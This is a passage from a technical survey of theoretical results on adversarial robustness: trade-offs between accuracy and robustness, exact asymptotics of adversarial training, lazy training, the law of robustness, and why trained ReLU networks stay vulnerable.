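In the two-cloud model, a learner with enough data can be both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution in which this is impossible. The first entry of the input, x₁, equals the label y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d entries is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is about 3/√d. One such entry is a very weak predictor of the label, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

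An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η can shift the mean of every weak entry from ηy to −ηy. At d = 784 this takes a change of only 0.21 per entry, too little to change the sign of x₁. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of q then has a robust accuracy of at most

pq / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, this bound is 19q, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on unperturbed inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%.

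The proof compares an attacked input with label +1 whose strong entry is correct and an unattacked input with label −1 whose strong entry is wrong. In both, x₁ = +1 and the weak entries point to −1, and the two inputs have exactly the same distribution. An accurate classifier must usually output −1 for the unattacked input, so it also outputs −1 for the attacked one, which is a mistake. The unattacked kind makes up only a share 1 − p of all inputs, whereas the attack can produce the other kind from a share p. A small gain in ordinary accuracy can therefore lower robust accuracy by up to p/(1 − p) times as much.

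A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attacker, but ordinary training does not find it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak entries are slightly stronger (η ≥ 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975, a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, has more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. With adversarial training, its ordinary and robust accuracy both reach p.

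Linear classifiers trained on MNIST show a similar pattern. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. The two-cloud model has the same kind of cut-off. Maximising (w·θ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂ gives a weight of size |θᵢ| − ε to each entry where |θᵢ| exceeds ε, and zero to all others.

### Must natural data have the same trade-off?

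Tsipras and colleagues describe the trade-off as a property of their distribution, and it disappears if either of two assumptions fails. If the strong entry is always correct, a classifier that uses only x₁ is perfect with or without an attacker. If the weak entries are twice as informative, with η = 6/√d, and the attacker is limited to ε = η/2, their average still gives the right label 99.87% of the time under attack.

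Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, write that many natural problems clearly have a predictor with the best ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy. For photographs, the usual example is human vision. Javanmard and colleagues point to an example by Raghunathan and colleagues in which ordinary and robust accuracy conflict only because the learner has too few samples.

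Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. They add that networks might rely on such features even if a perfect robust classifier exists, and would then lose accuracy when adversarial training removes those features. This claim about what networks learn may well be true, but the theorem about all classifiers does not support it, because the theorem covers only data for which no accurate and robust classifier exists.

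In experiments on MNIST, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy on small subsets of the data but lowered it on the full dataset. The drop could come from an unavoidable conflict in the data between accuracy and robustness, or from a network or training method that can't find the best robust classifier.

### How the Gaussian min-max theorem works

The results above either give bounds or assume unlimited data. Other results give the exact error of adversarially trained linear models when n and d both go to infinity with the ratio n/d fixed. Their main tool is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi developed from an inequality by Gordon.

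Ordinary least squares is a good example of how it works. Suppose the training outputs are Xθ₀ + ω, where X is an n × d matrix of standard Gaussian entries and ω is noise with variance σ² per entry. The learner chooses θ to minimise the length of the residual, which is ‖ω − Xe‖ with e = θ − θ₀. The length of a vector is its largest overlap with any vector u of length at most 1, so training solves

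min over e, max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1, of u·ω − u·Xe.

The theorem applies to problems like this one, which are convex in e and concave in u. It allows us to replace the term u·Xe, which contains nd random numbers, with

‖e‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·e,

where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors with n and d entries. In the limit, the two problems have the same optimal value, and their solutions e have the same length.

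The new problem is easy because the best directions are obvious. The vector u should point along ω − ‖e‖g, whose length is close to √n · √(σ² + ‖e‖²), and e should point along h, whose length is close to √d. Only the length r = ‖e‖ is left to choose:

min over r of √n · √(σ² + r²) − r√d.

Setting the derivative to zero gives r² = σ²d/(n − d) for n > d, which is the known error of least squares. With two examples per dimension, r² equals σ².

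### Adversarially trained regression

Javanmard and colleagues apply this method to regression with an ℓ2 attacker. The attacker can move the prediction x·θ by ε‖θ‖ in either direction, so the worst squared error on one example is

(|y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖)².

This removes the attacker from the problem but makes the length of θ matter as well as its distance from θ₀. The reduced problem therefore has five scalar unknowns instead of one, and a computer can solve it quickly. If s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖² is the ordinary risk (the expected squared error on a new input), the adversarial risk is

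s² + 2√(2/π) ε‖θ‖s + ε²‖θ‖².

Even with unlimited data, there is an unavoidable trade-off between ordinary and adversarial risk, because a shorter θ reduces the effect of an attack but predicts less well. The best compromises are always scaled-down copies of θ₀. If θ₀ has length 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, then θ₀ has an ordinary risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 2.05. Shortening it to 52% of its length gives the lowest adversarial risk, 1.76, but raises the ordinary risk to 1.23.

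With finite data, the effect of adversarial training depends on n/d, the ratio of examples to dimensions. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, moderate adversarial training lowers even the ordinary risk, because it limits how closely the model fits noise. This benefit shrinks as n/d grows. At n/d = 10, ordinary risk barely changes for small ε, then rises as ε grows. As n/d goes to infinity, adversarial training with a suitable ε can achieve any of the best trade-offs between ordinary and adversarial risk.

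The ordinary risk also peaks as d/n varies, a pattern known as double descent. Without an attacker, the peak is at d/n = 1, where the formula for the least-squares risk becomes infinite. Stronger adversarial training moves the peak to larger d/n. Simulations with d = 1,000 agree closely with the predicted trade-off curves.

### Adversarially trained classification

The same method gives exact results for classification in the two-cloud model. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi derived them at about the same time as Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis did in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020). For a decreasing loss function, the worst-case attack can again be solved for explicitly, and the resulting loss depends on y(w·x) − ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attacker and the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attacker. The theorem then predicts ‖w‖, the overlap of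 w with θ, and the length of the part of w orthogonal to θ. Putting these three numbers into the formulas at the start of this section gives the error with or without an attacker.

These results describe harder problems than the one Schmidt and colleagues study, because ‖θ‖/σ stays fixed as d grows. If ‖θ‖ = σ, even the best classifier is wrong 16% of the time, and the learner needs a number of examples proportional to d.

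The curves change at a threshold in n/d, above which no linear classifier gets every training example right under attack. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi give the threshold as the solution of a small optimisation problem. If ‖θ‖ = σ, the threshold is about 3.7 examples per dimension without an attacker and about 1.5 against an ℓ2 attacker with ε = ‖θ‖/2.

With an ℓ2 attacker, adversarial training has no effect on ordinary accuracy below the threshold, because the maximum-margin classifier points in the same direction for every ε. Above the threshold, adversarial training improves ordinary accuracy. With an ℓ∞ attacker, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy below the threshold, while above the threshold ordinary accuracy first rises with ε and then falls. Simulations with d = 400 match the predicted curves almost perfectly.

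Taheri and colleagues also find that, against ℓ∞ attacks, the best ε to use in training is typically larger than the attack's ε at test time, and that the gap narrows with more training data. For ℓ2 attacks with ε up to ‖θ‖, they prove that the robust error approaches its lowest possible value as n/d goes to infinity.

With the same isotropic Gaussian noise and the same ℓ2 attacker, regression has an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but classifying two Gaussian clouds does not. This is because shortening w changes a regression prediction but not the sign of w·x, which determines the predicted class. Even in Gaussian models, whether robustness reduces accuracy depends on the task and the norm.

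### Robust and non-robust directions

Round Gaussian clouds have the same variance in every direction, whereas images vary much more in some directions than in others. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, divide the entries of the input into blocks with different variances. The inputs come from a single Gaussian centred at the origin, and the label is the sign of θ₀·x plus noise. An entry is robust if its natural variation is large compared with the change an attacker can make to it. Tanner and colleagues derive a system of eight scalar equations that gives the exact errors. They do this by analysing an algorithm called approximate message passing instead of using the min-max theorem.

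Adversarial error is the sum of ordinary mistakes and boundary errors, which are correctly classified inputs close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push them across it. If all entries of the input are of one kind, the effect of adversarial training on both errors vanishes as the data grow, at least as fast as d/n, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of training examples. If the input has a robust and a non-robust block of entries, training that protects the non-robust block more strongly reduces boundary errors but increases ordinary mistakes. A theorem gives conditions under which the total error falls if the attacker is weak enough.

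If the attack acts mainly in directions perpendicular to θ₀, which carry no information about the label, strong enough adversarial training removes the boundary errors without harming accuracy. Attacks along θ₀ force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and one particular training strength is best. Tanner and colleagues report similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of clothing images, where protecting all directions equally worked well.

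The true boundary runs through the middle of the data cloud, so an attack that causes a boundary error can also change the correct label, as in the isoperimetric theorems for balanced classes. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) therefore considers attacks that leave the correct label unchanged.

All these formulas describe the end of training. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) extends the exact analysis to the course of training under stochastic gradient descent, the method practitioners use.

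### When can Gaussian inputs stand in for real ones?

A linear classifier uses an input x only through the sum w·x. If no single term dominates this sum and the entries of x are not too strongly dependent, the sum is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, even when the entries are not. Gaussian data with the same means and covariances should then give the same errors. Researchers call this Gaussian universality and have proved versions of it for many kinds of ordinary training.

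Taheri and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian error formulas for adversarial training of linear classifiers also hold for non-Gaussian data. They replaced the Gaussian noise in the two-cloud model with entries of +1 or −1 and trained against an ℓ∞ attacker. Both the ordinary and the robust errors matched the Gaussian formulas. The conjecture is plausible because the attacker lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₁, which doesn't depend on the input, so the attack adds no new dependence on the data distribution. But noise with independent, two-valued entries is an easy test, and the pixels in photographs are neither independent nor two-valued.

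A single influential entry can make the Gaussian approximation inaccurate. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the sign of the strong entry x₁ matches the label 95% of the time, with or without an attack of size 0.21. The sign of a Gaussian entry with the same mean and variance would match the label 98% of the time without the attack and 94% with it.

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) gives conditions under which universality fails in ordinary training. It distinguishes several properties that are all called universality. One is that the value of w·x on a new input becomes Gaussian, and another is that a model's performance matches its performance on Gaussian data. With squared loss, the performance can match even when w·x is not Gaussian.

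An attacker can remove this exception. For fixed weights, the ordinary squared error depends only on means and covariances, but the adversarial risk also depends on the average absolute residual. This average is 0.80s for a Gaussian residual of standard deviation s, and s for a residual that is always s or −s. A model can therefore have the same ordinary risk on two datasets but different adversarial risks.

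Nonlinear classifiers provide the clearest case in which learning to be robust doesn't take more examples than learning to be accurate. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every entry of x is +1 or −1 and agrees with the corresponding entry of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 undoes every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, so it can learn to be robust from a single example.

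With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.08, the rounding classifier trained on one example has an error of about 0.5%, and attacks with ε below 1 do not increase it. Gaussian classes with the same means and covariances have centres 0.16 from zero in each entry. An attacker with ε = 0.16 can therefore give both classes the same distribution, so that no classifier does better than guessing. Without an attacker, the two datasets are about equally easy to learn, so one cannot tell from ordinary accuracy that the Gaussian model is wrong about robustness.

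The same thing happens with some real images. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, and adding a fixed rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed to become robust. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the same kind of layer made no significant difference.

The exact formulas are also hard to extend to nonlinear models, including random features models, because the attacker's best perturbation no longer has a simple formula. Taheri and colleagues suggest approximating it with a single gradient step, which would be accurate only where the network is close to linear.

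## Do networks trained close to their random start stay vulnerable?

Two models of training stay close enough to random networks for exact analysis. In a random features model, the first layer of a two-layer network keeps its random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. In lazy training, more of the weights can move, but the network is so wide that each one moves very little. The network then stays nearly linear in its weights:

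f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇_θ f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ lists all the trained weights and θ₀ is their random starting value. The second term on its own is the neural tangent model. It behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and the inner product of these features at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel. Both models are linear in what they train, so theorists can prove that gradient descent fits the data, but both are still nonlinear in the input x.

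### Why lazy training leaves the gradient in place

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the one-step attack to lazily trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Training changes only the first layer. In the scaling used so far, each weight vector starts with a length of about 1, and training may move it by at most C₀/√(md), where C₀ is a constant. With d = 784, m = 100,000 and C₀ = 10, this limit is about 0.11% of the vector's starting length.

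The theorem applies to any input chosen before the weights, including a training example. With high probability, one gradient step of relative length about 1/√d flips the answer of every network in this range at once. No training method, including adversarial training, can therefore find a robust network there. As a corollary, for any distribution of inputs with norm √d, every network in the range has a robust error of at least 90% with high probability.

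Such a network can still be accurate because many tiny changes add up. The permitted movement changes each neuron's value wᵢ·x by at most C₀/√m. About m/2 neurons are active, and the output divides their sum by √m, so training can shift the output by up to about C₀/2. The starting output is of order 1, so a shift of this size is enough to correct its sign.

The same movement has much less effect on the input gradient, whose length starts at about 0.71. Moving the weight vectors directly changes the gradient by at most about C₀/(2√d). It can also switch neurons on or off, but only those whose value at x was already within C₀/√m of zero. In the example above, about 2,500 of the 100,000 neurons are that close, and switching all of them would change the gradient by about 0.16. The effect of switching shrinks like m^(−1/4) as the network gets wider. The gradient therefore stays close to its random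 starting value during training, and the argument for untrained networks still applies.

These estimates also show how much robustness lazy training can add. If training raises the output to C₀/2 and leaves the gradient at 0.71, the relative distance is about 0.7C₀/√d. This distance still shrinks as d grows, but a large C₀ can make it much longer than in a random network.

The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and about exp(d^0.24). Ignoring constants, no such width exists until d reaches about 3 million, so the evidence for ordinary networks comes from experiments.

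### Lazy training on handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues trained networks to distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST, shrinking the images to vary the input dimension d between 25 and 784. They stopped training if any weight vector left the permitted range. Every network had a test error below 1%, and the relative length of the smallest successful gradient step fell roughly like 1/√d.

They then trained networks adversarially, moving the weights back into the permitted range after each step, and tested them with a multi-step attack. With m = 1,000 and C₀ = 10, accuracy collapsed once the attacker could change the input by about 5/√d of its norm. At d = 784 this is 18%, compared with a median of 2.4% for the random linear classifier. Lazily trained networks can therefore be several times more robust than random ones, although the relative change needed to fool them shrinks with d at the same rate.

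This decline probably comes from the restriction on the weights, not from the images. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments with enlarged digits, unrestricted adversarial training kept the relative distance roughly constant. The comparison is loose because shrinking a digit also discards detail.

In a further test at d = 784, the attacker could change each image by up to 20% of its norm. Adversarial training produced fully robust networks once Wang and colleagues let the weight vectors move slightly more than 25/√(md), which is 2.8% of their length at m = 1,000. With a smaller range, robust accuracy quickly fell to zero. Because C₀ = 25 is close to √d = 28, the direct change in the gradient is no longer small, and the asymptotic theorem constrains the result only weakly. Small weight movements can therefore make a real network robust if they are large enough to change its input gradient.

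### One hyperplane separates the perturbations

To increase the loss at an input x with label y, an attacker moves x along −y∇f(x). In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) collected these perturbations for many inputs and gave each one the label of its input. They proved that, for a random two-layer ReLU network, a single hyperplane separates the perturbations labeled +1 from those labeled −1.

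The separating direction is s = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, which is also a single attack direction for most inputs. At any input fixed in advance, the inner product of s and the gradient is about 1/2, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 in a wide network at d = 784. It is therefore positive at all n inputs unless n is exponentially large in d or m. Perturbations with label +1 then point away from s, and those with label −1 point towards it.

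The proof assumes nothing about how the labels relate to the inputs, so the result would hold even for random labels. The network's gradients all lie on one side of a hyperplane, and the attacker uses the label only to choose which way to move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the perturbations stay separable after lazy training, with s still computed from the starting weights. Those weights alone are therefore enough to find a direction that changes the trained network's output at nearly every input.

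One experiment on CIFAR-10 imitated lazy training by using a very small learning rate to train a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. A linear classifier fitted the one-step perturbations perfectly throughout training and also classified perturbations of test images well, although no linear classifier could fit the images themselves. With a learning rate 100 times larger, the perturbations were no longer perfectly linearly separable but were still easier to classify than the images. The weights moving farther may not be the only cause of this change. As the network's errors on the training data become small, the loss gradient also carries less information about the label. Making the softmax outputs more uniform when generating the perturbations restored some of the separability.

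### When extra width hurts random features models

In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived the exact test error of random features models under attack. They found a formula for the worst perturbation in the limit of large n, m and d, and showed that the random features then behave like Gaussian features with the same covariance. This let them calculate the error with the Gaussian min-max theorem, as for linear models.

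In their model, the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and the correct output is β·x plus noise of variance τ², where β has length 1. The attacker may change the input by ε in the ℓ2 norm. With no attacker, the test error peaks when the number of features m equals the number of examples n, then falls to its lowest value at infinite width.

With an attacker, infinite width is often no longer best. For three examples per dimension, no noise and ε up to 0.5, the error is lowest at a finite width larger than n and rises beyond it. With ε = 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, the error in some settings rises with width over the whole range.

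Against a strong attacker (ε ≥ 1), the adversarially trained model does worse at every width than a model that always predicts zero. Training could produce the zero model by setting all the output weights to zero, so adversarial training must be overfitting, finding weights that do at least as well as the zero model on perturbed training examples but worse on perturbed new ones. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched the formula closely.

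These results are for regression with a linear target. The extra features add capacity to fit noise but are not needed to represent the target, so width could help more when the target is more complicated.

### From the random start to full training

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, compare several kinds of training on a nonlinear task with unlimited data. The inputs are again standard Gaussian vectors, and the target is the quadratic function x·Bx − tr B, where B is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Sensitivity is the average squared length of the model's input gradient, divided by the same average for the target. Test error is the average squared error divided by the target's variance. A model that always outputs zero has a sensitivity of 0 and a test error of 1.

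If training adjusts the whole first layer of a network with a quadratic activation, the network learns the m directions in which B is largest. A very wide random features model learns a fraction α² of the target's variance, where α measures how well the covariance of the random weights matches B. For example, suppose B acts equally on a tenth of the d directions and is zero on the rest. If the random weights are spread evenly over all directions, α² is 0.1, so the random features model's test error is 90% of the target's variance. A fully trained network needs only d/10 neurons to learn this target completely.

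In both cases, the test error and the sensitivity add up to 1, which Dohmatob and Bietti describe as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They add up to 1 because each model learns the best approximation available to it, so its error is perpendicular to the learned function. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared sizes of the error and the learned function then add up to the squared size of the target. For quadratic functions of this kind, the average squared gradient is proportional to the variance, so sensitivity also measures how much the model has learned. A model that has learned less is flatter, but that does not make it more useful under attack.

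Full training raises a random network's sensitivity if the target function is steeper than the starting network and lowers it if the target is flatter.

Dohmatob and Bietti also examine models that keep the random starting function. For the neural tangent model, they state in a theorem that the starting function leaves the test error unchanged but adds its own sensitivity. These two claims cannot both hold for an optimally trained model unless the starting function is negligible. With a quadratic activation, the neural tangent term can represent the starting function exactly, so the best fit cancels both the function and its sensitivity. If training does not cancel the starting function, it increases both the test error and the sensitivity.

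Their analysis of random features does not have this problem. Full training removes the effect of the starting output weights, while early stopping leaves part of it and increases both error and sensitivity. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' theorem because, at widths comparable to d, cancelling the starting function would require changes about as large as the weights, far outside the lazy range.

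Zhu and colleagues also bound a network's average sensitivity to random, rather than adversarial, changes to the input. For lazy training, their bound rises with width, then falls and levels off at a constant. On MNIST, the sensitivity of networks with 16 to 16,384 neurons per layer also rose and then fell as width increased. Earlier bounds by other researchers grew with the square root of the width, which suggested that very wide networks are fragile. The constant limit agrees better with the theorems on random networks, in which width has little effect.

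Zhu and colleagues prove that, in two-layer networks that start with tiny weights and leave the lazy regime, sensitivity early in training tends to zero as the width grows. But the output of a ReLU network without biases equals ∇f(x)·x, so the output tends to zero whenever this gradient does. The theorem therefore describes a network that has not yet learned anything, so it does not show that wide networks are robust once they fit the data.

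### The law of robustness

The results so far concern particular ways of training. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, asked whether a network of a given size can fit its data smoothly, regardless of how it is trained. They conjectured that any two-layer network with m neurons that fits n random ±1 labels must have a Lipschitz constant at least of order √(n/m). The inputs here have norm 1 instead of √d, so every slope is √d times larger than in the scaling used above.

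Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a more general version. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels better than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has about md parameters, which gives the conjectured √(n/m). The theorem requires weights of at most polynomial size and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. This means that any function with Lipschitz constant Λ varies by only about Λ/√d around its average on random inputs, as on a sphere.

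The proof combines this concentration with a count of the available functions. The outputs of a single function with Lipschitz constant Λ, chosen before the data, barely vary across the n inputs, so they match random labels with probability only about exp(−nd/Λ²), up to a constant in the exponent. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) essentially different functions, ignoring logarithms. One of them can fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/Λ², which rearranges to the law.

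Suppose that n = 60,000 and d = 784, as in MNIST, but the labels are random. With all constants and logarithms set to 1, the law gives these figures for a two-layer network:

| Parameters | Neurons | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant | Distance it can guarantee, relative to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 77 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 1 million | 1,276 | 6.9 | 15% |
| 47 million | 60,000 | 1 | 100% |

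The last column uses the fact that an output of +1 or −1 cannot reach zero within a distance of 1/Λ. About one parameter per example can be enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit takes about d times as many. In experiments by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, the Lipschitz constant stayed roughly the same as d grew when the network had n neurons, and grew like √d when it had only 10n/d neurons.

The counting argument needs moderate weights because unlimited weights allow infinitely many different functions. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law of robustness. Shmalo (2026) proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that two-layer ReLU networks cannot violate it, which settles the original conjecture for these networks up to a logarithmic factor.

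Shmalo's proof uses the kinks in the network's output. Each neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, and at almost every point of that hyperplane no other neuron has a kink to cancel the bend. The slope therefore jumps there by the size of that neuron's contribution. If the function has Lipschitz constant Λ, its slope cannot jump by more than 2Λ, so every contribution is bounded however large the original weights are, and the counting argument works again. For other activations, the conjecture is still open at most widths.

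### Are enough parameters enough?

The law's condition is necessary for smoothness but not sufficient, as lazy training shows. With inputs of norm 1, a random ReLU network has a gradient of length about 0.71√d at any width, and Wang and colleagues prove that the length stays above √d/4 throughout the lazy range. At d = 784, the random network's gradient has length about 20, and the lower bound is 7. A lazily trained network with 47 million parameters is therefore still steep, although the law would allow a Lipschitz constant of about 1.

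Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved that a random features model fitted to its training data is not robust at any number of parameters, even when it satisfies the law's condition. But the neural tangent model is robust once it has enough parameters, provided that its activation is even, meaning σ(−t) = σ(t). The ReLU is not even, so this result does not contradict Wang and colleagues' theorem.

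The law does not apply directly to a classifier whose output jumps between −1 and +1, because its Lipschitz constant is infinite. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a law for such classifiers by replacing the Lipschitz constant with a measure of how stable their outputs are. If a classifier's error rate on its training data is below the lowest rate achievable on new data, its stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)), where p is now the logarithm of the number of classifiers available. This bound never falls below order 1/√d.

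Neither version addresses robust test error, and Bubeck and Sellke left the connection as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) takes a first step by showing that a smooth fit to noisy labels has a small robust error on the training data but not on new data. For example, suppose a network fits every training label exactly with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the attacker can move an input by 0.1. The squared error under attack is then at most 0.01 on the training examples. If the label noise has variance 0.25, the squared error on new examples is at least 0.25, even without an attacker.

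From this gap, More and colleagues derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d) for general data, the same order that earlier work had found without considering attacks. The bound is very weak in high dimension. With n = 60,000 and d = 784, for example, n^(1/d) is only 1.014. For functions with a small robust error, their bound also depends on the size of the perturbation.

Their bounds do not depend on the number of parameters, so they cannot show that a larger network has a lower robust test error. The number of parameters enters only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry. Hassani and Javanmard argue that the law may not be the right way to judge whether larger networks are more robust, because a robust model need not fit noisy training data exactly. In their random features model, the lowest robust error sometimes occurs with fewer parameters than training examples,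 where an exact fit is generally impossible.

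## What remains when all the weights are trained?

Lazy training keeps every weight close to its random initial value. Even when the weights move much farther, part of the random initialization may remain in directions orthogonal to the training data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that this remaining part makes a trained network vulnerable. Other theorems show that training itself can create vulnerability. On data made of many clusters, ReLU networks tend to learn averages of the clusters, which are easier to attack than features that match individual clusters.

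### Weights that training never changes

Suppose all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace, and let q be the number of dimensions perpendicular to it. For the two-layer network f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), the gradient of the output with respect to one weight vector is

∇_{wᵢ} f(x) = (aᵢ/√m) σ′(wᵢ·x) x.

This gradient is a multiple of x, so each step of gradient descent adds some combination of training inputs to wᵢ. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace never changes. For example, if a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to it keep their starting values. Melamed and colleagues train only the first layer, but the gradient would still be a multiple of x if they also trained the output weights.

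The perpendicular parts also stay random. On the subspace, the network's output does not depend on them, so they influence neither the course of training nor which neurons are active at an input x in the subspace. After training they are still independent Gaussian vectors ŵᵢ. If an attacker adds a perturbation z perpendicular to the subspace, the output becomes

f(x + z) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢσ(cᵢ + ŵᵢ·z), where cᵢ = wᵢ·x.

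In these directions, then, the trained network behaves like a random network with trained biases cᵢ.

If A neurons are active at x, the perpendicular part of the input gradient is a sum of A independent Gaussian vectors, and its typical length is √(Aq/(md)). Melamed and colleagues prove that, at any width, the length is at least 0.71 times this value with probability at least 1 − exp(−q/16). When half of the neurons are active and the data lie in a subspace with half of the dimensions, the typical length is 0.5, compared with 0.71 for the whole gradient of a random network.

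To prove that the answer flips, they move x along the perpendicular part of s = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, the direction that also works for most inputs to an untrained network. With high probability, a change of length at most

8√2 · |f(x)| · (m/A′) · √(d/q)

is enough, where A′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to f(x). If A′ is a quarter of the neurons and q = d/2, this is 64 times the output, whereas the gradient suggests a distance of only about twice the output.

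The flip theorem also requires q ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows at most three neurons at d = 784. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of their technique. The network's resemblance to a random one suggests they are right, since Montanari and Wu needed no upper limit on width for random networks.

Training can raise the output at x above order 1, its size in a random network. Melamed and colleagues argue informally that the output stays small at the training points closest to being misclassified. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yf(x))), flattens exponentially as yf(x) grows, so training almost stops once these outputs reach about log²d. If d = 784, the data fill 153 dimensions, half of the neurons are active and the output is 5, the gradient gives a distance of 7.9, or 28% of the norm of a typical input. With the same output and the same share of unused dimensions at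 d = 150,528, the distance is 2% of the norm.

The figure of 153 dimensions is the number of directions that hold 95% of the variance in MNIST. For CIFAR-10 the number is 216 out of 3,072. But the theorem applies only if the data lie exactly in the subspace. The remaining 5% of the variance can cause training to change the other weights, and the theorem does not cover how far they move.

### A smaller start and weight decay

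Since the perpendicular weights keep their starting size, initializing them smaller reduces the vulnerability. If the weights start with standard deviation 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, the perpendicular gradient has length at most 1/√d with high probability. By the linear estimate, flipping an output of order 1 then takes a perpendicular change about as long as the input.

Weight decay has the same effect more gradually. It adds (λ/2) Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖² to the training loss, which multiplies each perpendicular part by 1 − ηλ at every step of size η. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and d = 784, the perpendicular parts shrink by a factor of √(2d) in about 74,000 steps, and the gradient bound is then again 1/√d.

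Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks with 784 inputs, using points from a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. When they divided the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor, perpendicular and unrestricted attacks needed longer perturbations. Attacks within the data subspace were almost unaffected, so vulnerability there must come from what the network has learned.

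### Why a large margin can make a network fragile

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study this learned vulnerability with a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. It concerns gradient flow on the weights, with the logistic or exponential loss. Once a two-layer ReLU network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, and their direction approaches a solution of the first-order optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions, for this problem:

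minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ lists all the weights and biases. Many networks fit the data, and gradient flow favours those that satisfy these conditions. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias. For a linear classifier through the origin, solving this problem also maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. For a network, the two goals can conflict.

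Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with d training inputs, each √d times a different coordinate vector, half labelled +1 and half −1. They compare two networks in which each input xⱼ has its own neuron, with output weight yⱼ. The first network uses weight vectors wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d and biases of −1. Each input then activates only its own neuron, and no change to it shorter than √d/2 can flip the sign of the output. The second network uses wⱼ = xⱼ/d and no biases. It gives the same outputs on the training data with smaller weights, so it does better on the margin problem.

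Without the biases, however, each training input lies exactly at the threshold where all the other neurons switch on. An attacker can move an input labelled +1 slightly towards all d/2 inputs labelled −1 at once. The neurons for those inputs each respond a little, and a total change of length √2 brings the output to zero. At d = 784, the network with biases withstands changes of length up to 14, while the one without them fails at 1.4.

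Their theorem covers every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width and however training began. The training inputs have norm √d and must be nearly orthogonal, with

n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(τ + 1)),

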